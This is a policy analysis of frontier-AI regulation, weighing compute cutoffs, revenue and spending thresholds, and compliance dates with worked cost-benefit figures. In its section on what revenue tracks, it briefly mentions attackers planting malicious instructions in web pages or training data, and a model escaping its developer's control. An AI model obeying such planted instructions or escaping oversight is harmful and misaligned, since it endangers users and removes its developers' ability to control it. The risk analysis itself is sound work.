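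Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that the true cost was many times higher because companies would also need a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for controlling how they build their products. Using figures from the Commission's own study, he put the cost at €193,000 to €330,050 to set up the system and assess one product, plus €71,400 a year after that, Tech Monitor reported. Commission staff replied that most companies making such products already had a quality management system, so counting it would be misleading, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021).

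The two sides disagreed because Mueller's figure fits a company that starts from nothing, while the Commission's fits one that already has the system. CEPS (2021), the research institute behind the Commission's cost study, objected on similar grounds to a claim that the Act would add 17% to all AI spending, saying that the 17% was an upper bound that ignored what companies already did. The Commission did make the comparison harder to follow by taking most of its figures from the study but leaving out some categories of cost, as Haataja and Bryson (2021) pointed out in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act*.

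An agency should not use any of these amounts for a frontier rule, because they are for single applications in sensitive uses. The same applies to a German government estimate in *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act* of about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year for a high-risk system. The EU's code of practice covers the most capable models, but it gives no cost and says only that work on systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources".

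The lesson about baselines does carry over, because the largest American developers already have most of what a federal rule would require. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that California's heavier duties apply to about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice, since developers offer the same models everywhere. The European Commission has been able to demand information, test access and recalls since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

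Some of these duties have not started, so the baseline changes from year to year. The audit and framework duties in Illinois begin on 1 January 2028. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in March 2027, a large developer would have to arrange its first federal audit by March 2028, two months after the Illinois duty began. For a company under both laws, the federal rule would add only whatever the federal audit required beyond the state one, so counting the full $1 million would overstate the cost.

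The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the state's bill prepared for the final votes, quotes supporters who called the duties on large companies minimal compared with what those companies already did voluntarily. It also quotes the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, which said the bill required an impractical amount of planning and would burden startups most. The supporters were probably right about a company like Anthropic. The industry group's complaint is more plausible for a developer with no safety staff, but California's revenue test exempts most such companies from the heavier duties.

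A federal rule with lower thresholds would cover some of those companies. The research lab described earlier, which has only basic duties in California, would count as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, and nearly all of the added duties would bring new costs. A developer whose largest model used 5 × 10^25 operations would have done even less of the required work, because the California and New York laws don't cover it. If it sells in Europe, it may already have done some of that work for the AI Act.

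Including existing laws and company practices in the baseline reduces the rule's estimated benefits as well as its costs. If they already lower the yearly chance of a catastrophic accident from 4% to 3%, the agency can count only reductions in the remaining 3% as benefits of a federal rule. An agency that left state laws out of the baseline for benefits but included them in the baseline for costs would greatly overstate its rule's net benefits.

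Two features of the baseline are uncertain enough to justify a second calculation. Companies can abandon their voluntary commitments, in which case a federal rule would add more cost and more protection than it appears to add today. The FRONTIER Act would also override some state duties. The analysis would then have to subtract the state compliance costs developers no longer paid from the rule's costs, and any protection lost with those duties from its benefits.

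### Comparing cutoffs of 10^27, 10^26 and 10^25

This example uses invented numbers of developers and assumes they all have the same duties. Two developers have models above 10^27 operations, and six more have models between 10^26 and 10^27. These eight already comply with state laws, so a federal rule costs each an extra $1 million a year. Lowering the cutoff to 10^25 adds 20 developers that are new to such duties, at $2 million each.

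The last two columns show how much each step would have to lower the yearly probability of an accident to break even. The smaller accident causes $1 billion in property damage and 50 deaths, for a loss of $1.65 billion. The larger one causes a loss of $100 billion.

| Cutoff | Developers covered | Total cost a year | Cost of this step | Reduction needed for a $1.65 billion loss | Reduction needed for a $100 billion loss |
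|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 2 | $2 million | $2 million | 0.12 percentage points | 0.002 percentage points |
| 10^26 | 8 | $8 million | $6 million | 0.36 percentage points | 0.006 percentage points |
| 10^25 | 28 | $48 million | $40 million | 2.4 percentage points | 0.04 percentage points |

For the last step, $40 million ÷ $1.65 billion = 2.4%, so covering the extra 20 developers would have to prevent one such accident about every 41 years. For the $100 billion accident, it would have to prevent one every 2,500 years.

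An agency that compared the 10^25 cutoff only with having no rule would correctly find that the cutoff needs a total reduction of 2.9 percentage points, but it would miss how unevenly the burden falls. The first eight developers account for less than half a point, and the other 20 for the remaining 2.4.

Twenty developers is a high figure for the last step. The estimates in the previous section suggest that only about six more developers a year would release a notable model between the two cutoffs. With six, the step would cost $12 million and need a reduction of only 0.7 percentage points. But those estimates leave out many less prominent models, and a law that covers anyone who has ever trained such a model would reach more companies over time.

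The cost per developer matters just as much. At $330,000 each, 20 developers would pay $6.6 million, and the step would need a reduction of 0.4 points. At $5 million each, they would pay $100 million, and the step would need 6.1 points. If a delayed release cost each developer $5 million a year on top of the original $40 million total, the total would rise to $140 million, and the step would need 8.5 points. The agency would learn more from asking developers about delays than from refining its estimate of paperwork hours.

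### The size of the loss

The $1.65 billion figure comes from adding the FRONTIER Act's two tests for catastrophic harm, with each death valued at $13 million. Economists derive this amount, called the value of a statistical life, from what people will pay to lower a small risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to reduce their risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death.

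The $13 million per death is an assumption, and Commerce would have to replace it with the value that federal agencies currently use. The choice makes little difference because property damage is most of the loss. At $10 million per death, the loss would be $1.5 billion and the last step would need a reduction of 2.7 percentage points. At $16 million, the loss would be $1.8 billion and the step would need a reduction of 2.2 points.

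The agency's assumption about how severe an accident would be matters far more. Under the bill, an incident counts as catastrophic if it meets either of two tests. The last step would need to reduce the risk by 4.0 percentage points to break even if an accident caused $1 billion in damage and no deaths, or by 6.2 points if it caused 50 deaths, valued at $650 million, and no property damage. But both tests are minimums, and a successful attack on a power grid or the release of a dangerous pathogen could do much more harm.

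A rule can also prevent accidents of different sizes. Suppose covering the 20 developers lowered the yearly chance of the $1.65 billion accident by one percentage point, which is worth $16.5 million. The step would cover its $40 million yearly cost if it also lowered the yearly chance of the $100 billion accident by 0.0235 percentage points, which is worth $23.5 million. The agency can therefore show which combinations of reductions would be worth $40 million a year, instead of having to choose and defend a single accident.

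### Whether the rule would achieve the reduction

Calculating the reduction a rule needs to break even doesn't show that the rule would achieve it. If both cost $40 million a year, a rule that made developers file blank forms would need the same 2.4-point reduction as one that made them protect their models from theft.

The figure for the $100 billion accident can be especially misleading because a reduction of 0.04 percentage points sounds easy to achieve. Nobody could confirm the reduction from experience, since we would expect a decade without an accident with or without the rule. Almost any rule looks worthwhile if the agency assumes a large enough disaster and doesn't explain how the rule would prevent it.

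One way to make the claim easier to examine is to break it into steps. Suppose that in a given year there is a 10% chance that one of the 20 added developers has a dangerous model, and a 10% chance that such a model would cause an accident if nobody intervened. Suppose also that the rule's tests have a 50% chance of revealing the danger, and that there is a 60% chance the developer then fixes a problem it would otherwise have left alone. The rule lowers the yearly probability of an accident by:

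10% × 10% × 50% × 60% = 0.3 percentage points

If the accident would cost $1.65 billion, that reduction is worth about $5 million a year, far less than the $40 million cost. It is worth $300 million a year if the accident would cost $100 billion. With the smaller loss, the rule would break even only if there were about an 80% chance that one of the 20 had a dangerous model.

All four percentages are guesses, but evidence could improve some of them. An agency could look at how often evaluators find serious problems in models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and how often developers change a model or postpone its release as a result. Audit records under the Illinois law could help from 2028, although they will mostly concern the largest companies. The chance that a dangerous model causes an accident will remain much harder to estimate.

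### When most of the danger is in a few models

The average cost per developer doesn't show which developers pose the danger. If only one of the 20 added developers has a dangerous model, $38 million of the $40 million goes to supervising the other 19. The agency could instead give all 20 a screening test at $100,000 each and impose the full duties only on the one that fails. This would cost $4 million and break even at a reduction of 0.24 percentage points, provided that the test identifies the right developer.

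The danger may also be concentrated among the largest models. Suppose the rule lowers the yearly chance of a $1.65 billion accident by 2 percentage points for models above 10^27, by 0.75 points for those between 10^26 and 10^27, and by 0.25 points for those between 10^25 and 10^26. The table compares this case with one in which dangerous capabilities have spread to smaller models, so that the reduction for models between 10^25 and 10^26 is 3 points. Amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

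| Cutoff | Cost of this step | Benefit of this step, danger concentrated | Total net benefit, danger concentrated | Benefit of this step, danger spread | Total net benefit, danger spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 2 | 33.0 | 31.0 | 33.0 | 31.0 |
| 10^26 | 6 | 12.4 | 37.4 | 12.4 | 37.4 |
| 10^25 | 40 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 49.5 | 46.9 |

When the danger is concentrated, 10^26 is the best of the three cutoffs. The benefits of a 10^25 cutoff still exceed its costs overall, but lowering the cutoff from 10^26 to 10^25 costs an extra $40 million a year and prevents only $4.1 million a year in expected harm, which leaves the country $35.9 million a year worse off.

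A more costly accident could reverse this result even if the probabilities stayed the same. With a reduction of 0.25 points, the last step breaks even when an accident would cost $16 billion. An agency that thought a typical catastrophe would cost more than that should prefer the lower cutoff, even though most of the danger comes from larger models.

When the danger spreads, 10^25 becomes the best cutoff even for the smaller accident, because the last step down to it gains $9.5 million a year. The danger could spread by late 2028 if compute needs keep falling threefold a year, since many of the developers between the two cutoffs could then train models that only the leaders could train two years earlier.

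The cost of the last step, lowering the cutoff from 10^26 to 10^25, might hardly change over the same period. The formula in the previous section gives 15 new models a year between those cutoffs in both 2026 and 2029. If their developers' compliance costs also stayed level, the benefits of the lower cutoff would grow relative to its costs each year, unless defences improved as quickly as dangerous capabilities spread.

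Some of the evidence for this spread comes from opponents of compute thresholds. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, warned on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation that Commerce's thresholds might miss high-performing models. The Chamber of Progress similarly objected to an earlier version of California's bill, which used a $100 million compute-cost threshold. It said this could leave out smaller models that posed real risks, and asked for a test based on capabilities and uses instead. If Congress keeps compute as the trigger, the same objection supports a lower cutoff.

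## Should coverage depend on a developer's revenue or spending?

The previous section compared compute cutoffs assuming that every covered developer had the same duties. An agency following Circular A-4 has to analyse a size test based on revenue or spending as carefully as the compute cutoff, because the size test determines which developers pay most of the rule's costs.

In the 2003 Circular A-4, OMB tells agencies to consider different requirements for large and small firms, based on expected differences in compliance costs or benefits. Small firms may find a rule more costly, especially if compliance involves large fixed costs. But OMB also warns that it is inefficient to burden one part of an industry more heavily solely because that part can better afford it. Doing so can burden the most productive firms with costs out of proportion to the damage they cause. An agency can therefore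 justify heavier duties for a rich developer by showing that its models are more dangerous or that each dollar it spends on compliance buys more protection, but not by pointing to its wealth alone.

### What revenue tracks

Revenue tracks some kinds of risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a system used by hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies. An attacker who hid malicious instructions in web pages or training data could make it malfunction across the economy, even if the model had no catastrophic abilities. A developer's revenue roughly indicates how many customers such a failure would reach.

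Sales are a much poorer guide to the catastrophes that the frontier laws define, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A single capable user could make the weapon. A developer that gives its model away can have millions of users and almost no revenue, and a model stolen before release has no customers. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post from the last weeks of California's debate, points out that a model above 10^26 operations is no safer when a lean start-up trained it. The post argues that the exemption contradicts the bill's own reasoning, not that the law should cover more companies. It considers the risks small and the bill too costly for companies of every size.

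The usual argument for sparing small firms is that fixed costs burden them more. *A Guide for Government Agencies* (2010), from the federal Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, gives the example of a rule that costs a company with $1 million in sales about as much as one with $10 million, which can spread the cost over more output. The guide cites an estimate that regulation cost firms with fewer than 20 employees nearly $6,975 per employee a year, almost 60% more than it cost firms with over 500.

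Those are averages for ordinary businesses, whereas a frontier developer can have few sales and an enormous budget. The $2 million a year estimated earlier for a developer new to all the duties is 0.4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but 10% for one with $20 million. The research lab in the earlier example has $20 million in revenue but spends $500 million a year on AI, so the $2 million is only 0.4% of its AI spending. Comparing the cost with revenue greatly overstates the burden on a company funded mainly by investors.

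The remaining reason is ability to pay, which seems to have mattered a good deal in California. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. It described the companies above the threshold as "better-resourced", but OMB does not accept ability to pay as a reason by itself.

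New York's original RAISE Act based coverage on a developer's computing costs, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the switch to California's revenue threshold narrows the group of developers with heavier duties and may make it easier for large developers to comply in several states. Any threshold shared by the states would have made compliance easier in the same way, whether or not it was based on revenue.

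### When an exemption saves more than it gives up

A small-firm exemption can still be efficient. Bradford, in *Does Size Matter*, an economic analysis of such exemptions, observes that the fixed costs of regulation and some of the variable ones show economies of scale, while a rule's benefits generally grow in proportion to the size of the firm. Suppose compliance costs a firm a fixed amount *F* plus a share *v* of its revenue *s*, and the rule's benefit is a share *b* of its revenue. Covering the firm is worthwhile if:

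*b* × *s* > *F* + *v* × *s*, which means *s* > *F* ÷ (*b* − *v*)

If the fixed cost is $1.5 million, the variable cost 0.1% of revenue and the benefit 0.4% of revenue, the revenue threshold should be $500 million, where cost equals benefit. Exempting a firm with $100 million in revenue saves $1.6 million in costs and gives up $0.4 million in benefits.

This calculation suits frontier AI rules poorly because their main benefit depends on the model. If covering a developer prevents $4 million of expected harm a year regardless of its revenue, exempting the firm with $100 million in revenue costs the country $2.4 million a year. An agency would need evidence that danger rises with revenue before it could use the calculation to defend a revenue threshold.

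Any threshold also gives firms a reason to stay below it. *Out of Control* cites France, where a threshold at 50 employees distorts firms' growth. An employer with 49 workers may not hire a 50th if the extra duties would cost more than that worker would earn for the business.

The same pressure is probably weak at a $500 million revenue line. Suppose crossing it adds $1.9 million a year in costs and the developer keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales. The developer would need $9.5 million in extra sales to cover those costs, so only one that expected to end up between $500 million and $509.5 million would gain by keeping its revenue below the line. A company growing 50% a year would pass through that range in about 17 days.

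Outsourcing is a more serious worry. The newsletter warns that large buyers can hand a regulated activity to smaller, exempt suppliers. A bank with $20 billion in revenue that trained its own frontier model would face California's heavier duties. If it instead paid an independent lab with $300 million in revenue to train the same model, neither company would face them.

### The Regulatory Flexibility Act

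OMB notes in Circular A-4 that a rule affecting many small firms may also require analysis under the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980. That act applies to rules that go through public notice and comment, as regulations under the US House's FRONTIER Act would. According to the SBA's guide, the agency counts the regulated firms by size, estimates the economic effect on each size group, and determines whether the rule would have a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities.

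Under the Regulatory Flexibility Act, an agency can certify, with a factual basis, that a rule will not have a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities. Otherwise, it publishes an initial analysis with the proposed rule and a final analysis with the finished one. These describe the affected small entities and their compliance burden, and examine alternatives that would achieve the same goal with less burden on them. Since 1996, courts have been able to review whether agencies comply with parts of the act. The act requires agencies to study and explain their choice, but it doesn't require them to exempt small firms or choose the option that burdens them least.

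The SBA sets size standards for small businesses by industry. The Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Size Standards* (2014) reported standards for 1,047 industrial classifications. Most standards use average annual receipts or the number of employees. About 97% of employer firms qualified as small, according to an older account in Tax Notes. A small business must also be independently owned and not dominant in its field.

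A company that could pay for a 10^26-operation training run out of its sales would usually be too big to qualify as a small business. At the rental prices that Heim and Koessler used, the chips alone would cost about $70 million, which would put the company over the limit if its industry's limit were $40 million in average receipts. A conglomerate's AI subsidiary would fail the independence test, however small its own sales.

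A lab that paid for the same run with investors' money might well qualify as a small business, because money raised from investors doesn't count as receipts. The research lab with $20 million in yearly sales would be under the $40 million limit, but it would also be a *large* frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act. Commerce could therefore have to study how to protect a small business from duties that Congress wrote for large developers. If there were only one or two such labs, Commerce could probably certify that their number was not substantial.

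### Which dollars to count

Total revenue is easy to check because companies already keep audited accounts, but it includes sales that have nothing to do with AI. Out of Control cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Very few of them will ever train a frontier model, so a $500 million threshold burdens hardly any of them today. However, it gives those considering training a frontier model one more reason to license someone else's.

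Counting only AI revenue, as Anthropic's framework does, avoids that problem but requires companies to separate AI revenue from other revenue. Suppose ten million customers pay $20 a month for office software, or $2.4 billion a year, and the company adds an AI assistant at no extra charge. If it attributes 10% of the price to the assistant, its AI revenue is $240 million. If it attributes 30%, its AI revenue is $720 million, which is above the framework's $500 million threshold. An agency would have to write rules for allocating revenue and then audit companies' allocations.

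The cost of a single training run is a better indicator of a model's danger than the developer's revenue. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that legislators added this condition because critics expected cheaper computing to bring many ordinary models above 10^26 operations. At $70 million per 10^26 operations, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26. If the price of computing halves in two years, the same money buys 2.9 × 10^26. A cost test therefore works like a compute threshold that rises as computing gets cheaper, even if better algorithms are making smaller runs more dangerous.

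Total spending on AI development is the best of these measures for most purposes. It reflects how much a company invests in advancing its models, and it can cover companies that have no sales. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high spending threshold spares start-ups, reduces pressure toward market concentration, and lets officials focus on the few companies that matter most.

However, the FRONTIER Act's definition of spending is too broad in two ways. It includes money for AI security and evaluation, so a developer that had spent $980 million over 36 months would cross the $1 billion threshold if it then spent $25 million protecting its models from theft. It also covers all artificial intelligence, so a carmaker's research on self-driving would count alongside its spending on a general-purpose model. Congress could exclude both kinds of spending without changing the $1 billion threshold.

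The FRONTIER Act's higher tiers require both revenue and spending, so the only effect of the revenue condition for a large developer is to exempt companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years but taken in $50 million or less. Such a company spends an average of at least $333 million a year on AI. Compliance costs of $2 million would be at most 0.6% of that, so the fixed-cost argument can hardly justify the exemption. The heavier duties also include securing unreleased models and assessing internal use, which matter before the first sale. This weakens the better defence of the exemption, that a company without sales may not have released a model for anyone to misuse.

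Changing "both" to "either" would cover those developers, but at the present amounts it would also cover any frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue over three years, however little it spent. An "either" test would need a much higher revenue amount. Using spending alone would be simpler.

### Five invented firms

In the table, each firm has a general-purpose model above the cutoff of 10^26 operations. The start-up built its model from an openly released one that another developer had trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and added only 2% to that compute. Yearly amounts stay the same for three years unless the table gives a different figure. Anthropic's framework uses an "either" test, with thresholds of $500 million a year in AI revenue and $1 billion a year in AI research spending.

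| Firm | Revenue and AI spending | California and New York | June 2026 federal draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | $20B revenue and $15B AI spending a year | Heavier duties | Heavier duties | Very large | Covered |
| Laboratory with no sales | No revenue; $3B AI spending over 36 months, $1.4B of it last year | Basic duties | Exempt | Base tier | Covered |
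| Small AI affiliate of a conglomerate | $10M revenue and $200M AI spending a year; parent earns $40B, almost none of it from AI, and spends $170M on AI | Heavier duties | Heavier duties if the parent counts; otherwise exempt | Large if the parent counts; otherwise base tier | Not covered |
| Foreign open-weight developer | $300M revenue and $700M AI spending a year | Basic duties | Basic duties | Large | Not covered |
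| Start-up that retrains an open model | $30M revenue and $20M AI spending a year | Probably not covered | Exempt | Base tier or not covered | Not covered |

All four tests cover the large laboratory, but their results differ for nearly every other developer. The laboratory with no sales has enough money to train a leading model, but only Anthropic's framework would give it the heavier duties. The June draft's revenue condition would exempt it entirely. The conglomerate's affiliate spent less than half as much last year but has the heavier duties in California and New York because its parent earns revenue from other products.

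The foreign developer is a large developer under the FRONTIER Act on these figures, but it could dispute how much of its spending counts. The bill counts only spending "in interstate or foreign commerce", which in American law normally means commerce among the states or between the United States and other countries. A developer that paid local staff and bought local chips might argue that little of its $2.1 billion qualifies, even though its model could be on thousands of American computers. Under any test, it would be hard to collect a penalty from a company with no American assets.

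Whether the start-up is covered depends on whose training compute it has to count. In California and New York, a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model. The newsletter Out of Control reads this as the developer's own computing, which would exclude the start-up. A reader of the newsletter objected that the definition of a frontier model also counts the original training run. Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53 Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers* likewise describes the total as cumulative. The newsletter's reading seems better, because the words about what the person has used would otherwise add very little to the definition.

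The FRONTIER Act's definition lacks those words. It covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the cutoff, so the reader's objection is stronger there. Many companies retrain open models. If 1,000 of them each had to spend $100,000 a year on release reports, the total cost of $100 million a year would make this ambiguity economically significant by itself. Restoring the state wording would remove most of the ambiguity.

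### Affiliates and look-back periods

Counting affiliates prevents a company from avoiding a revenue test by moving its model into a subsidiary with no sales. The New York State Senate's text and California's both cover direct and indirect control. The FRONTIER Act's narrower wording could make a company's duties depend on how its group is structured, which no regulator should want. If a holding company stands between the conglomerate and its AI affiliate, the bill counts the group's revenue and its $1.11 billion of AI spending, so the affiliate is large. If the conglomerate owns the affiliate directly, a literal reading counts only $600 million of spending and leaves the affiliate in the base tier.

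Even the broader wording leaves out investors without control. Suppose a cloud company owns 40% of a lab without controlling it and supplies $2 billion of computing. The cloud company's revenue does not count, so the lab may still qualify as small under a revenue test. A spending test counts the $2 billion if the lab pays or owes money for the computing, whoever its shareholders are.

The look-back period matters most for companies that grow quickly. Suppose a lab makes its first sales in July 2027 and takes in $80 million a month. Under the calendar-year test in California and New York, its 2027 revenue of $480 million is too low to make it a large developer in 2028, even though it earns $960 million that year. It becomes subject to the heavier duties in January 2029, 18 months after its first sale. The FRONTIER Act adds up revenue from the preceding 36 months on the first day of every month,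 so the same lab would meet the bill's revenue condition on 1 August 2027.

A three-year total also keeps a company covered for a while after it cuts back. A lab that spent exactly $1 billion on AI during 2027 and nothing afterwards would remain above the spending threshold until early 2030. That is reasonable, since its models would still exist and someone could still steal them. However, monthly checks require a company near a threshold to recalculate its own and its affiliates' figures 12 times a year.

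### Would the lines reach start-ups, or miss dangerous models?

Opponents of these laws often warn that size thresholds that look high today will eventually cover start-ups. The warning has some merit because the state laws set fixed dollar amounts, which inflation erodes. After ten years of 2.5% annual inflation, $500 million would be worth $390 million in today's money, and the FRONTIER Act's $50 million would be worth $39 million. Congress could index the amounts to inflation, which would be cheaper than raising them by rulemaking.

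But training costs fall much faster than inflation erodes a spending threshold. Over two years, inflation would reduce the threshold's real value by about 5%. In the earlier example, where algorithms and chips both improve, the spending needed for a given capability falls by 94% over the same period. An unchanged threshold could therefore cover slightly more companies of a given size but miss many more with a given capability. Raising it only to match inflation would correct the first error but miss slightly more of the capable companies.

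amuse on X, a conservative newsletter, made a more specific complaint about the FRONTIER Act in September 2026. It warned that if only a few organisations can assess models, a company with $5 billion in revenue can keep one on retainer and wait, while a lab of 12 engineers cannot. The post acknowledges that only very large developers need a licensed verifier, so the comparison greatly overstates the burden of verification on small labs.

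The newsletter's point about emergency orders is stronger, because they apply in the base tier too. If Commerce stopped a small lab's work on its only model, the investors and engineers might leave before the lab could win its case. Exempting small labs from the orders would be a poor answer, since the orders are for imminent catastrophes. The newsletter instead proposes early review of any order that halts development. It also proposes published waiting times for assessors and a way to carry valid evidence from one assessor to another, which would reduce the fixed cost of compliance. In the calculation above, cutting that cost from $1.5 million to $600,000 would move the efficient revenue line from $500 million to $200 million, so cheaper assessment would weaken the case for exemptions.

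The opposite complaint is that exemptions leave dangerous models without supervision. Newsom made a version of it when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models could prove as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered, or more so. He was objecting to cost and model size as triggers, but his argument also applies to revenue. The heavier duties cost $2 million a year, so they are worth imposing on a developer, whatever its revenue, if they lower the yearly chance of the $1.65 billion accident by about 0.12 percentage points.

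California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and may recommend changes, the National Law Review notes. The Assembly committee expected that the changes could include criteria based on what models can do. Out of Control advises companies that rely on the exemption to plan for losing it.

### Lighter duties instead of an exemption

A lighter tier of duties partly avoids the choice between the two errors. If the basic duties cost $100,000 a year, they have to lower the chance of the smaller accident by only 0.006 percentage points to justify their cost, a twentieth of the reduction required of the heavier duties. An agency could reasonably impose the basic duties on every developer above the compute cutoff, including those with no sales.

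Whether they achieve even that depends on what they require. California's basic report gives the developer's website and contact details, the model's release date, languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any restrictions on them. Only large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, so a regulator could read a small developer's full report and learn nothing about whether its model was dangerous. The FRONTIER Act appears more useful here. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill lists risk assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators among the contents of the release report, and does not limit them to large developers.

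A lighter duty can also be close to an exemption if developers face no civil penalties for violating it. New York requires every frontier developer to publish the basic report and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. But the act's civil penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large developers. A laboratory with $3 billion in spending and no sales could ignore both duties without facing these penalties. An analysis that assumed full compliance in the lighter tier would overstate the tier's costs and benefits.

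## When should the duties take effect?

A rule's compliance date affects its costs and benefits even when the cutoff, size tests and duties stay the same. In the 2003 Circular A-4, OMB says that delay can forfeit benefits, as when a fishery loses too much of its spawning stock before a rule begins. OMB also says that lead time can lower costs, because an industry that plans production a year or more ahead can comply far more cheaply if it has time to change its plans. OMB recommends no particular period, so an agency has to estimate both effects.

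### How much a delay has to save

Suppose a delay lasts *d* years, the rule would prevent expected harm worth *b* a year, and the delay saves developers *S* in compliance costs. The delay pays only if:

*S* > *b* × *d*

If the duties take effect later, developers avoid running costs while they wait and pay less to set up when they comply. The avoided running costs can't justify a delay on their own, because a rule worth having prevents more harm each year than it costs to run. A delay is justified only if the saving on set-up costs makes up the difference.

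Take the eight developers above 10^26 operations from the earlier comparison of cutoffs. Together they pay $8 million a year in running costs, and the rule prevents about $45 million a year in expected harm. Suppose setting up costs each developer $6 million with three months' notice, $2 million with 12 months and $1.5 million with 24. Giving three months' notice instead of 12 would then add $4 million per developer, about the cost of delaying one release by 24 days at the earlier figure of $5 million a month.

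The table shows total costs, in millions of dollars, over the first 24 months after the agency issues the rule. In the last two columns, the risk rises steadily, doubling each year, and the rule prevents a constant share of it.

| Compliance date | Set-up cost | Running cost | Harm not prevented, constant risk | Total, constant risk | Harm not prevented, doubling risk | Total, doubling risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
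| 3 months | 48 | 14 | 11 | 73 | 12 | 74 |
| 12 months | 16 | 8 | 45 | 69 | 65 | 89 |
| 24 months | 12 | 0 | 90 | 102 | 195 | 207 |

With constant risk, 12 months is narrowly the best of the three dates. Delaying the rule from month 3 to month 12 saves $38 million in compliance costs and gives up $34 million in harm reduction. If the rule prevented more than about $51 million in harm a year, three months would be better. With doubling risk, the same delay gives up $53 million in harm reduction, so three months is clearly better.

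A second year of delay is much harder to defend. It saves $12 million and gives up $45 million with constant risk, or $130 million with doubling risk. It would be worthwhile only if the rule prevented less than $12 million of harm a year, which is not much more than the $8 million the rule costs to run.

The table assumes that developers who rush comply as well as those who take their time. If rushed safety plans prevented only half as much harm until month 12, the total for a three-month deadline with doubling risk would rise from $74 million to $101 million, and a 12-month deadline would again be better. An agency should therefore find out what developers can do in three months before using a forecast of rising risk to justify an early date.

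Discounting hardly matters over such short periods. At 7%, the higher of OMB's two rates, the 12-month totals fall from $69 million to about $66 million and from $89 million to about $85 million. The ranking of the three dates stays the same in both cases.

### The schedules compared

The entries for the FRONTIER Act follow the text that the US House of Representatives published in July 2026.

| Law or bill | Duty | Lead time |
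|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | All duties on developers | 3 months from signature |
| New York RAISE Act | All duties on developers | About 12 months from signature; originally 90 days |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety frameworks and audits | About 19 months from passage, to January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Duties for new models | 12 months from entry into force |
| EU AI Act | Commission's enforcement powers | 24 months |
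| EU AI Act | Duties for models already on the market | 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act | Reports on new models | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Frameworks, audits and registration | 12 months from enactment, or 90 days after first qualifying if later |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verification | 12 months after Commerce licenses a verifier with room for a client, or 90 days after first qualifying if later |

The federal dates may well change. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September, Representative Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a floor vote was possible in December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), citing Politico, reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by the start of December, Representative Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte. Her version would expand incident reporting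 and require audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Developers could need more time to prepare for those audits than for those in the July text.

Congress may also be slow to pass a law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that two of three speakers at a December event did not expect a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. One of them, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, called three years "a lifetime in AI" when objecting to a proposed three-year bar on state rules.

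If Congress passed the July schedule at the end of 2027, large developers would have to publish federal frameworks by the end of 2028. By then, the biggest companies would have been under California's law for three years, New York's for two and the main duties in Illinois for one, so they would need little of the federal grace period. It would mainly help developers that the state revenue tests exempt from the heavier duties, such as the research lab with low sales and $500 million a year in AI spending.

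When state duties end also matters, because the July bill would override some of them. If state duties lapsed on enactment and the federal ones began a year later, the public would have less protection in between. In the earlier example, state laws and company practices together lower the yearly chance of a $1.65 billion accident by one percentage point. Losing that entire reduction for a year would have an expected cost of $16.5 million, though companies would probably keep some of their practices.

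Congress could avoid the gap by ending each state duty on the day its federal replacement begins. Trahan's outline of 19 November would go further and keep state laws that protect the public more than the federal bill does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### How much time developers have needed

California's duties took effect 94 days after Governor Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025. Anthropic published its framework for the law in December, before the deadline. But its voluntary safety policy dated from 2023, so it only had to adapt existing procedures.

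Developers had a year from August 2024 to prepare for the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. But the code of practice, which describes one accepted way to comply, was published on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it within weeks, and Meta refused. The signatures are weak evidence that the companies were ready, because the Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2026, so a company could sign first and finish its preparations later.

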